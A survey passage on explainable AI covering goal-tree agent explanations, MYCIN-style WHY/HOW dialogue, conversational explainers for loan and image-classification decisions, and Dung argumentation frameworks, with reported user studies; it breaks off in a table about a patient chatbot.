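The program works down from the main goal until it reaches actions that the robot can carry out. If a step has a condition, the program checks it against the stored beliefs. The robot's camera has recorded that the door is shut, so the program adds the step "open the door". If the door had been open, the program would have skipped that step.

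Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, describe how such an agent answers a question afterwards. It typically keeps a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions, and when a user asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects from the log the beliefs and goals that go into the answer. The selection needs a rule. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, compared three, which would give these answers in the kitchen:

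- The parent goal, directly above the action in the tree: "I wanted to get the dishwasher ready."
- The enabling belief, which satisfied the condition: "The door was shut."
- The next action or goal: "I was going to pull out the rack."

Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, report that experiment along with two others and find that the best rule depends partly on the action's place in the tree. In one experiment, 20 people with no knowledge of firefighting chose the most useful explanation for each of 16 actions by a simulated leading firefighter. The table gives the share of choices for each kind of explanation, in per cent:

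| Kind of action | Parent goal | Goal above that | Enabling belief | Next action or goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a set, all of which the agent must do | 25 | 16 | 50 | 9 |
| Step in a fixed sequence | 43 | 14 | 34 | 10 |
| One of several alternatives | 8 | 8 | 85 | 0 |
| Done only under a certain condition | 2 | 2 | 97 | 0 |

If the agent does something only under a certain condition, it is natural to mention that condition, because it made the difference. The robot, for example, opens the door only if it is shut. Its owner gave the order and already knows the goal, but she may not have noticed that the door was shut.

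People who knew the task tended to prefer explanations that gave goals. Eight navy instructors explained the actions of characters in a simulated fire aboard a ship. They chose the parent goal in 51% of cases for steps in a sequence, and the goal above it in 50% of cases for actions in a set. Thirty people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5. On average, they found parent goals more useful than enabling beliefs for every kind of action tested. Explanations that gave the next action or goal were rated 3.4 for actions in a set, the highest rating of all, but no more than 2.0 for other kinds of action.

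Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices learn more from beliefs because these are harder to guess from the context, and that experts may not realise how easily a novice can infer the goal. Lay users are mostly novices, which would favour explaining by beliefs. But TU Delft's course wiki page *Types of explanations* (2023) summarises a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which both adults and children preferred a robot's explanations to give goals rather than beliefs, the adults more strongly. The experiments differ in both tasks and participants, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results is due to expertise.

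Harbers and colleagues recommend giving both the parent goal and the enabling belief by default. Such an explanation is still short. When the navy instructors wrote their own explanations, 62 of the 88 contained a single belief or goal and the other 26 contained two. If the action is one of several alternatives, they recommend replacing the parent goal with the goal above it. Otherwise a cook might explain that he is cycling to the shop because he wants to go there, when the useful answer is that he wants to buy ingredients.

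These explanations depend on how the programmer drew the tree. If "open the door" had been placed directly under "load the cups", the robot would have behaved the same way but given a different parent goal as its reason. Harbers and colleagues make this point and advise programmers to design the tree carefully. They also suggest adding background beliefs that the agent always holds, which make its explanations more informative without affecting what it does. These beliefs may help a trainee, but they are not the agent's reasons in Malle's sense, because they make no difference to its behaviour.

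### Adding what the agent prefers

A condition explains why an option was available but not why the agent chose it over the others. Malle explains that choice with valuings, a third type of reason alongside beliefs and desires. A valuing expresses a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, added valuings to goal trees.

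Their example is Jo, an academic who wants coffee while visiting a colleague, Ann. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and the machine needs a staff card. Ann has good coffee in her office if she is there. A shop a few buildings away has very good coffee if Jo has money. The tree contains these three options with their conditions. Each option also has a rating for quality, cost and distance, and Jo cares most about quality.

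To explain a choice, the program collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preference for the chosen option over any others that remained. If Jo has money and could borrow a card but Ann is out, the explanation is that he went to the shop because he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. If he had gone to Ann's office first and found her out, the program would add that he had tried and failed to get coffee there. The program's actual sentences are less polished, such as "getShopCoffee has the best quality of coffee".

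The owner in the kitchen had expected the robot to start with the cups, and a valuing would let the robot explain directly why it didn't. Suppose its tree also contained a plan to carry the cups over first and put them on the worktop while it opened the door. It could then reply, "I could have brought the cups first, but I would have had to put them down and pick them up again."

In one of two surveys by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people recruited online ranked five explanations of Jo's choice of coffee. They preferred the one that combined a valuing with the relevant beliefs and the one that made a specific comparison, for example that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. They ranked both above an explanation that gave only beliefs and one in the style of Harbers and colleagues, which gave a goal and the beliefs that enabled the action. The explanation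 that just called the coffee the best available ranked lowest, except when Jo had gone to the shop, which did have the best coffee.

The other survey was about a software assistant, and many of the people invited to take it were students. Participants preferred explanations that included valuings, beliefs and desires, and valuings were most strongly associated with a high rank. They did not prefer explanations that also mentioned which later step an action had prepared for. Similarly, the pancake makers mostly gave low ratings to the next action. Both surveys measured which explanations people liked and did not test whether reading them helped people predict the agent.

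### A system with no explicit goals

Many systems have no goal tree. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) used *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river full of logs. A program can learn this game by trial and error. It keeps a table that estimates, for each situation, how well each move will turn out in the long run, and it normally makes the move with the highest estimate. If the estimates in one situation are −3 for up, 1 for left, 4 for right and 0 for down, the frog will normally move right. The programmers had a goal in mind when they decided what to reward, but the table contains no goal or belief to cite, so a truthful explanation based on it would be that "right" had the highest estimate.

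Ehsan and colleagues therefore collected explanations from 60 people, who explained their moves aloud as they played the game. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and software transcribed what the player said, which the player could then correct. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these explanations to train a neural network that translates the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence. For an upward move, one of its sentences begins "The path in front of me was clear". Ehsan and colleagues call these sentences rationales and state that they do not necessarily reveal how the agent made its decision.

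The researchers trained two versions of the network. One received only the seven-by-seven squares around the frog and tended to produce short rationales about the next move. The other received the whole board and produced longer rationales that sounded as if the frog was planning ahead. In the first of two user studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one chosen at random from the players' explanations, and the one the researchers considered the players' best. The network's rationales scored higher than the random ones for confidence, human-likeness, justification and understandability, but lower than the best human ones. The random explanations were easy to beat because they were usually about some other situation.

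In the second study, 65 other people compared the network's two versions directly:

| Question | Short rationales | Whole-board rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

The moves were the same in both cases, so the rationales alone changed how capable the agent seemed. Some participants described the version with short rationales as thinking only about the current step. But human players made the moves in the studies, so the studies tested whether the sentences suited the moves. The results would be the same if the sentences had nothing to do with how a program plays. Ehsan and colleagues had also found that a learning program plays well when it can see only part of the board. If such a program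 made the moves, the whole-board rationales that people preferred could mention logs it never saw.

When a language model produces such sentences about itself, whether they are faithful is a separate and harder question. Other researchers try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese is developing methods to explain how an agent pursues and prioritises several intentions at once, because existing approaches often assume that it has a single goal or independent goals.

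### The objection from anthropomorphism

The argument for using reasons is that they are an efficient way to make behaviour predictable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The alternative is to predict a machine's behaviour from its physics or design, which lay users know little about. Goals are especially useful because they stay the same when circumstances change. In an example from Gyevnar and colleagues, someone who intends to drive home will still get there by another route if the usual road is closed. Likewise, if the robot's owner knows it is going to the dishwasher, she can expect it to go round a chair in its way, which she couldn't predict from a record of its wheel movements.

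Thellman and de Graaf add that people can't help inferring minds in robots, so designers should help them make the right inferences. In one of their experiments, 155 people watched a video in which someone distracted a robot called Pepper and moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen per cent attributed Pepper's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots do not form beliefs about what other people think, so these participants expected too much of Pepper. They were less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation.

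That result can support either side. It shows that people credit robots with understanding the robots lack, which may affect how people treat them. But the robot had given no explanation, and a simple reason explanation, such as "I last saw the ball under the blue cup", might have corrected the mistake.

The evidence about responsibility is more direct. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, studied how people judge Nao robots that fail at a task. When the failure seemed to come from a lack of effort rather than ability, observers attributed significantly more agency to the robot and, to a lesser extent, more responsibility. The wording of an explanation could plausibly have a similar effect. "I didn't want to carry the tray" suggests a choice, while "The tray was too heavy for my arm" suggests a limit that the manufacturer should have dealt with.

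The worry about feelings has less support, at least from Kopecka and Such, whose participants almost never expected a robot to mention feelings. But people might still believe a robot that claimed to be sad or afraid. *Explainable artificial agents* (Papagni, 2022) takes the middle position that artificial agents have no genuine mental states, but that attributing intentions to them is ethically acceptable as long as it remains obvious that they are artificial. Kopecka and Such suggest less anthropomorphic explanations where people are likely to overestimate a robot, especially one that looks very human.

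Designers could leave out the mental verbs and keep most of the benefit. "The door was shut, and I can't open it with cups in my gripper" lets the owner predict what the robot will do next time, and adding "I believed" or "I wanted" would not help her predict it better. None of these studies compared the two wordings directly, so we don't yet know whether leaving out the verbs leads to fewer false attributions. The objection is also weaker for a goal-tree agent than for the *Frogger* network. In a goal-tree agent, "the door was shut" corresponds to a stored belief that affected the robot's behaviour, whereas the *Frogger* network's sentences describe what a human player might have been thinking.

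When a user wants to know who is responsible, the causal history of a machine's action may be a better answer than its reason for acting. One of Kopecka and Such's participants expected Nadine, one of the study's three robots, to explain a load of laundry by saying "Because it's been programmed to separate lights and darks". Participants were about equally likely to expect such explanations from each robot, however human it looked.

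## How have systems explained themselves through dialogue?

One answer often leads to another question. If the kitchen robot replies that the dishwasher door was shut, its owner may ask why it can't open a door with cups in its gripper. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, could already answer some follow-up questions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it did so and includes several of its exchanges with doctors. Few patients could have followed the answers, but MYCIN matters for lay users too, because much of the later research was meant to correct its faults.

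### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as rules. Each rule had a number, a list of conditions, and a conclusion with a figure for the strength of the evidence: 0.8 meant "strongly suggestive" and 0.1 "weakly suggestive". To achieve a goal, such as identifying the organism that was making a patient ill, MYCIN looked for rules that could lead to it. Whenever it did not know whether a condition was true, finding out became a new goal, for which it tried more rules or asked the doctor. The goals therefore formed a tree, much like the kitchen robot's. In one published exchange, MYCIN was working on this branch:

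- Identify the organism
  - Find the organism's category (Rule 3 needs it)
    - Find out whether the patient caught the infection in hospital (Rule 37 needs it)

When MYCIN asked its 15th question, whether the infection was hospital-acquired, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category, and printed Rule 37 in English. It separately listed the conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

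Each time the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN's explanation moved up one level of its reasoning tree. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN interpreted this as "why does the category matter?", replied that the category was needed to identify the organism, and printed Rule 3.

MYCIN had numbered the conditions in its answers, so the doctor could go down the tree by typing HOW and a condition's number. When the doctor typed HOW 1.3 to ask how it had reached its conclusion about oxygen, MYCIN replied that Rule 27 had given evidence of 0.8 for an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that lives without it. When the doctor typed HOW 1.1 to ask about the staining test, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

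MYCIN translated its rules into English in a simple way. Programmers wrote all the rules with a set of 60 basic functions, each of which had a template for putting it into words. A new rule therefore got its English version automatically, and the printed rule always matched the one that MYCIN applied.

Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN looked up the words in a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and used about 50 patterns to classify each question. It could answer "why not" questions, such as why it had ruled out streptococcus. In that case, MYCIN found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reported that it had never tried the rule, because the rule requires a round organism and this one was rod-shaped. The answer singles out the fact that made the difference, as people expect when they ask a contrastive question. If someone asked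 why MYCIN hadn't identified the organism as *E. coli* when it had, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion.

### What a rule trace leaves out

MYCIN's answers are full or partial rule traces. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989), a review of the early systems, lists four problems with such explanations. They followed the structure of the program's knowledge base, which often made them hard to understand. They were long-winded, with internal calculations and repeated deductions. They gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview, and they took no account of what the user already knew or expected. Gilbert concludes that a trace may help an engineer find errors in the rules but is of limited value to a typical user.

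A trace also leaves out knowledge that the program never contained. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large amounts. In spring 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

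The program could not have given that answer. It could state, for example, that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10. If a doctor asked why it requested the calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivities as a step towards starting therapy. The programmers knew why calcium mattered, but the program only needed the threshold and the factor. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

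His solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the advice program itself and kept a record of its reasons. It started from two kinds of knowledge:

- A causal model of the field. Too much calcium, too little potassium and too much digitalis each make it likelier that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a life-threatening rhythm.
- General principles of treatment. If a finding can lead to a danger that the drug can also lead to, a patient with that finding should get less of the drug.

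XPLAIN searched the model for findings that fitted the principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each into the advice program. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could trace the check back to the principle and print the causal chain. If the doctor then asked about calcium, the answer was shorter and pointed out the similarity to potassium, because XPLAIN kept a record of its explanations. Its explanations also left out record-keeping steps, which would only have confused a doctor.

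This only works if someone can supply the causes, which a lender with a purely statistical model may be unable to do.

MYCIN's strategy, the plan behind the order of its questions, was also hidden in its rules. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives the example of a rule about whether a patient lives in crowded conditions. MYCIN must establish that the infection is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then ask about crowding. An experienced doctor will recognise a plan of going from general to specific. But MYCIN could not explain this order, because the plan existed only in how someone had ordered the rule's conditions.

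NEOMYCIN, the successor that Hasling and colleagues describe, stored the plan separately as 30 tasks and 74 rules for choosing among them. None of these mentioned medicine, so the same plan could in principle guide the diagnosis of other kinds of problem. In one consultation, the program asked how severe a patient's headache was. When the user typed WHY, it replied that it was trying to characterise the information it had just received and narrow down the possible diagnoses, and that severity is a characteristic feature of a headache. The user could also ask for the same explanation in general terms, with no mention of the headache.

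Strategic answers can be hard for lay users to appreciate. Trials of NEOMYCIN indicated that people need to understand the medical concepts first. A patient who is told that the program is "refining a hypothesis" learns little about why it asks how many people live in her house.

### Responding to "Huh?"

None of this helps a program choose the right explanation for a particular listener. One approach was to give the program a detailed description of the user's knowledge and goals, but *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) argued that no one could guarantee the description was complete or correct. Writing one by hand for every user would also take too long and introduce errors.

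Human experts can explain things without knowing exactly what the listener understands. In a conversation that Moore recorded, a teacher is helping a student with a programming assignment. When the student can only say "Oh… uh… uh…", the teacher suggests another way of solving the problem. The earlier explanation would have been better if the teacher had known exactly what the student understood, but the teacher relied on the student's reactions instead.

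*A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that records what each explanation was meant to achieve, how it tried to achieve it and what it assumed about the user. The system consults this record when the user reacts.

In a published example, the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to computer programs, tells a user to replace one command with another. The user asks why and learns that the change will make the program easier to maintain. The user asks why again. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to make the program easier to maintain. Most people would be asking why the change has that effect. The Advisor interprets the question this way because its record shows what it has just told the user. It answers that the new command has more general uses, and mentions a technical term.

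A user asks what a term means, gets a definition and types "Huh?". That doesn't identify what was unclear, but the system has a record that its last answer was a definition, so it tries another strategy and gives examples.

The approach depends on users saying when they don't understand. Margaret, the 72-year-old whose health app answered her with blood-pressure figures, put the phone down without replying, so the app had nothing to respond to. Gilbert noted in 1989 that people seldom asked computers for explanations, even in experiments where a person was secretly standing in for the computer. He suggested that they may not have expected a helpful answer.

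### A protocol based on real conversations

Most early models of explanatory dialogue came from theory. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, based theirs on transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues:

| Source | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court transcripts | 145 |
| Interviews by journalists | 118 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 85 |
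| Question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | 50 |

They labelled each part of a dialogue by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument, and then studied which parts followed which. The result is a set of rules for a conversation between an explainer and a questioner. At each point, the rules allow only certain moves:

| What has just happened | What may come next |
|---|---|
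| The questioner has asked something | The explainer explains, or asks what the question means |
| The explainer has explained | The questioner accepts the explanation, asks a follow-up question or challenges it, or the dialogue ends |
| The questioner has asked a follow-up question | The explainer explains further |
| The questioner has challenged an explanation | Either side accepts the other's argument, counters it or explains further |

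A challenge opens an argument inside the explanation. The argument can end when one side accepts a point or makes a counter-argument, and the conversation then returns to the explanation. One dialogue can contain several such arguments. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

Suppose the loan applicant with a score of 5 talks to a program that follows these rules. She asks why the lender refused her. The program asks whether she means this week's application, and she says yes. It then explains that she was one point short and that a missed payment had lowered her score by three. She objects that she has never missed a payment, which opens an argument. The program replies that its records show a missed credit-card payment in March. She says that the charge was fraudulent and that her bank cancelled it. The program accepts that the record may be wrong, which ends the argument. It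 then returns to the explanation, telling her that she would have scored 8 without the missed payment and how she can have the record corrected. She thanks it, and the dialogue ends.

A one-way letter could not have revealed the error so quickly. But the protocol only determines when the program may accept an objection. To decide whether it should, the program needs access to the evidence and a way of judging it. Systems that reason with formal arguments address this need.

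Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol on *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which two players compete to build railway routes. A program tracked one player's eye movements and predicted that player's plans. The other player received these predictions, with explanations, in a chat window and could ask questions or object. In this "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden researcher wrote the program's messages. In one dialogue, the program predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player suggested El Paso instead, and the program accepted this because the opponent was now looking there.

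Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the rules. The other five broke them because moves overlapped, as when a player asked a follow-up question and made an objection before getting an answer. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the researcher writing the messages was following the rules, so only the players could break them. There were just 14 players, all from one university, and the experiment didn't test whether they understood more.

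An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes a stage in which the participants examine whether the explanation has succeeded. Madumal and colleagues found no separate stage for this in their transcripts; people simply indicated that they had understood. A program that copies this behaviour will treat "I see" as a sign of understanding, even when the person is only being polite.

The protocol also requires the system to have different explanations available. *Information-Seeking Dialogue for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that users in an exploratory study of a similar dialogue system often asked for alternatives to the explanation they received.

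### How a conversational explainer works today

A conversational explainer answers questions about a model or a decision over several turns. It has to interpret each question, identify its type, run a suitable analysis on the model and put the result into words. Many of the questions that lay users ask about a decision fall into four types. The table applies them to the loan applicant, who earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. The lender accepts anyone with at least 6 points.

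| Type | Example | Analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | Compare her with a typical applicant, who earns £35,000, has missed no payments and has spent three years at one address | Missed payment −3, income −1, address −1 |
| Why not | Why didn't you accept me, when you accepted my colleague? | Compare the two applications | The colleague's income is £10,000 higher, and nothing else differs |
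| What if | What if I earned £33,000? | Calculate the score again with the new income | 5.6 points, still a refusal |
| How to get another result | What would get me accepted? | Search for changes that bring the score to 6 | An income of £35,000, or one more year at the address |

The explainer must also keep track of the conversation. If the applicant follows her "what if" question with "and if I waited a year as well?", the explainer has to keep the income of £33,000 and add a year, which gives 6.6 points. If it dropped the new income, it would calculate exactly 6. The lender would still accept her, but the calculation wouldn't answer her question.

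TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023, was an influential early version of this design. It translated a typed question into a command, ran it on the model being explained and filled in an answer. It worked with models that predicted diabetes, rearrest and loan default. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, object that systems of this kind rely on prewritten templates and can answer only a limited set of questions.

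Language models that can use tools remove much of that limitation. The developer gives the language model a description of each available analysis, such as "calculate a score" or "find the smallest change that leads to acceptance". When a user asks a question, the language model chooses an analysis and fills in the details. Other software runs the analysis, and the language model uses the result to write the answer. The language model can interpret wording that no one anticipated, or combine two analyses to answer one question.

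The numbers in the answer should still come from the analysis. A language model writes text that is likely to follow from what came before, and without a tool it may have no access to the lender's formula. If the applicant asks what income would have been enough, the model could answer "£40,000", which is plausible but wrong and could persuade her to wait for a bigger pay rise than she needs.

In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) argued that an explanation is trustworthy only if it draws on the same knowledge the system uses to solve the problem. Explanations written separately can become false when someone changes the program.

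Even when a system runs an analysis to answer a question, the language model may choose the wrong analysis, or drop a condition such as "if nothing else changes" when it writes the answer. Developers can guard against the second mistake by displaying the result of the analysis next to the text, or by having software compare the figures in the two. MYCIN guarded against the first kind of mistake by printing the full question as it had interpreted it before answering a WHY, so the doctor could see at once if it had misinterpreted the question.

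### Do conversations help?

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested whether discussing an explanation is better than studying it alone. Their 120 participants, from fields as different as psychology and engineering, saw explanations of how neural networks had classified images. Half then discussed an example in writing with a human expert they believed was a computer program. The other half read the material alone for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations.

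Participants took the same test before and after, in which they had to pick the most accurate of three networks. They saw five images, each with the networks' decisions and an explanation for each network. The networks' accuracy on a standard collection of images ranged from 56.5% to 84.1%, but they all gave the same answers for these five, so only the explanations could help participants choose. For example, a good network might rely on a cat's head and body, while a worse one also relied on the background.

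The study used two kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the network on similar images, and uses it to estimate which parts mattered. Participants also rated their trust in the explanation method from 1 to 7.

| Explanation and group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Trust before | Trust after |
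|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.15 | 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.40 | 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.22 | 4.42 |

Conversation helped participants with both methods, while reading made little difference. With LIME, they started barely above the 33% correct that guessing would produce, and they still chose wrongly almost half the time after talking to an expert. With Grad-CAM, they did well from the start but rated their own understanding at only about 4 out of 7, so people can evidently use an explanation successfully while feeling unsure what it means.

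The 60 conversations contained 397 questions. Many were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is, or about how the explanation method worked. Swartout's medical students had also asked what the program's terms meant, which was the one kind of question XPLAIN did not address. An explainer that handles only the four types in the loan table would leave many of these questions unanswered.

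The expert could provide information missing from the reading material, so the experiment doesn't establish that conversation itself made the difference. Better reading material might have closed some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test whether people could use good explanations, so they chose images for which the better networks had more sensible explanations. The rise in trust was therefore reasonable here, but a similar rise could contribute to overreliance if the explanations were misleading.

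Three of the same researchers worked on the 2025 study, which replaced the expert with a trained model called EMCEE. The team started with LLaVa-1.5, a model that processes images and text. The 60 conversations from the earlier experiment were too few to train it on, so they had the model generate 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In each round, a filter removed statements that appeared to be false, and the researchers trained the model on what was left.

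The main test had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, another to the original LLaVa-1.5, and the third read the material alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the EMCEE group scored much higher than both others on understanding, willingness to use the explanations, trust and ability to choose the best network. So the benefit of conversation does not depend on having a human expert. But no group talked to an expert, so the study didn't measure how close EMCEE came to one. LLaVa-1.5 is also an old model, and a current one might do well without EMCEE's extra training.

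EMCEE explains results that another method has already produced, and its answers come from what it learned in training, so the filter is important. The researchers trained the filter on examples from a set of 1,500 statements about machine learning and explanation methods, half of them false. It correctly judged 79.5% of statements it had not seen before. Three people then compared a sample of answers from the two models and found EMCEE's more accurate for every kind of question. The filter evidently helped, but its error rate would make it a poor substitute for calculating the applicant's score.

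### Timing, tone and repair

Mathur and Desai argue that an explanation is the whole exchange, including its timing, its tone and any repair of misunderstandings, and that accurate content is only part of it. A correct sentence may fail if it comes too early or sounds too blunt. The same answer may also have a different effect after a frustrating exchange than in a laboratory.

In one invented scenario, a student named Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, her AI tutor correctly explains that she should subtract 3 from both sides, then divide by 2. But her mistake is about which term to isolate first, not the arithmetic. A human tutor would probably notice the pattern and ask her what she thought was going wrong.

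The system that Moore and Swartout described in 1989 would at least have tried a different explanation the second time if Kimi had told it she was confused. A language model has access to the earlier turns and could, in principle, do better by working out the misconception from her mistakes. It is unclear how reliably current models do this. Mathur and Desai complain that most studies still show people an explanation and measure their response, which reveals little about how systems handle follow-up questions or repair misunderstandings. The comparison of EMCEE with LLaVa-1.5 has the same limitation where it rates answers one at a time. Such ratings can show that an answer is correct and clear, but not that the system detected a user's confusion. A better test would use students with a known misconception and check whether the tutor's third answer addressed it.

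Mathur and Desai offer their scenarios as provocations, not experimental results. The case for repair seems stronger than the case for tone, because changing a failed explanation gives the listener another chance to understand, whereas a warmer voice might only make her more willing to accept it. They recognise a related risk in another scenario, in which David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors, so it prioritised family-friendly parks. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or the assistant put the reason together afterwards. An assistant that can run analyses could check by making the recommendation again without his remarks, several times if its answers vary. If it kept suggesting the same place, it should give him a different reason.

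## How can an explanation be built from arguments?

A conversational explainer must decide whether to accept a user's objection, such as the loan applicant's claim that her missed payment was a fraudulent charge. Formal models of argument, which were designed for this kind of choice, record which arguments attack which others so that a program can calculate which ones can be accepted.

Arguments also suit the task because people already use them to explain their judgements. In his University of Gothenburg thesis, *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) analysed 12 medical dialogues and a set of typed chats in which one person explained an AI system's assessment of another's personality. In both, people often explained a judgement by giving supporting evidence. Feature attributions, a familiar kind of technical explanation, have a similar structure. Čyras, Rago and colleagues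 (2021) note in the survey *Argumentative XAI* that they link inputs to a result by positive and negative relations, much like points for and against a claim.

### Which arguments stand

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a model that ignores the content of arguments and considers only the conflicts between them. An argument framework, in this model, is a set of arguments together with a record of which attack which. Suppose a lender's framework contains three arguments:

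- A: The lender should refuse the loan because the applicant missed a payment.
- B: The missed payment was the bank's error.
- C: The bank's record rules out an error.

In a framework of three arguments, B attacks A, and C attacks B. To decide which arguments to accept, a program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats both steps with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. Here it accepts C, rejects B, and then accepts A because A's only attacker has been rejected. The set of accepted arguments, {A, C}, is the framework's grounded extension.

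Without C, nothing attacks B, so the program accepts B and rejects A. The lender can no longer cite the missed payment, but it may have other reasons to refuse the applicant a loan.

The grounded extension can also be defined without steps. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. The grounded extension is the smallest conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. The set {C} doesn't qualify because it also defends A, which it leaves out.

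The grounded extension is a cautious standard for accepting arguments. Suppose the applicant has a letter in which the bank admits the error, so that B and C now attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so the program has nothing to accept first and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their members. Here there are two, {B} and {A, C}, each a consistent position. To choose between them, the lender needs something from outside the framework, such as a rule about which document to trust. Until it has one, it can honestly tell the applicant only that the bank's documents contradict each other.

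### From a graph to a spoken answer

A dispute tree shows the applicant why certain arguments stand, which a list of those arguments doesn't. It presents the same result as a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent's argument for the decision goes at the top, and the opponent's arguments, which are all those that attack it, go below. The proponent replies to each of these with one argument, the opponent attacks the replies, and so on. The proponent wins if every branch ends with an argument that the opponent can't answer.

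The loan example has a single branch, with A at the top, then B, then C. Reading down the branch gives a spoken explanation: "We refused the loan because you missed a payment. You may think the bank made a mistake, but its record rules that out."

If the applicant could also object that the payment was late rather than missed, the tree would need a second branch containing that objection and the lender's answer to it. Each objection needs only one answer, so the tree leaves out spare replies, along with everything in the framework that has no bearing on the decision. These omissions are part of the selecting that people expect from an explainer. A program can shorten the explanation further in conversation by starting with A and mentioning C only if the applicant brings up the bank's error.

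In their survey, Čyras and colleagues distinguish systems that use arguments to make their decisions from systems whose decisions someone translates into arguments afterwards. A film recommender of the first kind left *Hulk* out of its suggestions to a user called Ana because an argument against the film defeated the argument for it. For systems of the second kind, the translation can be exact, as it is for a scheduling program. Each argument there stands for giving a job to a machine, and an attack between two arguments can show which jobs to swap to make the schedule more efficient. The translations of neural networks that the survey covers are only approximate.

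### Argument schemes and a chatbot for patients

One way to write the arguments is to fill in templates called argument schemes. The philosopher Douglas Walton and others have collected many of these for common patterns of reasoning, such as relying on an expert. Each scheme comes with critical questions about the usual ways such an argument can fail. For an argument that relies on an expert, one critical question is whether the person is an expert in the relevant field. In a program, each critical question becomes a possible attack on the argument.

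Castagna, Garton and colleagues (2023), in *EQRbot*, built a chatbot on a scheme they call Explanation-Question-Response (EQR). It combines reasoning from expert opinion with reasoning about what to do. The chatbot belongs to CONSULT, a system that helps patients manage chronic conditions. CONSULT takes in readings from heart and blood-pressure sensors, medical records, official clinical guidelines and the preferences of patients and their doctors. It builds an argument framework from these and calculates which arguments stand. In the published example, a pregnant patient called Frida has a fever and a headache from COVID-19, and the scheme looks like this:

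| Part of the scheme | Frida's case |
|---|---|
| Current situation | Her health record, fever and headache |
| Expert | The guidelines of NICE, a British health body |
| Field | Medical management of COVID-19 |
| Expert's opinion | Take paracetamol |
| New situation | Less fever and headache |
| Goal | Control the negative effects of the virus |
| Value | Her wellbeing |

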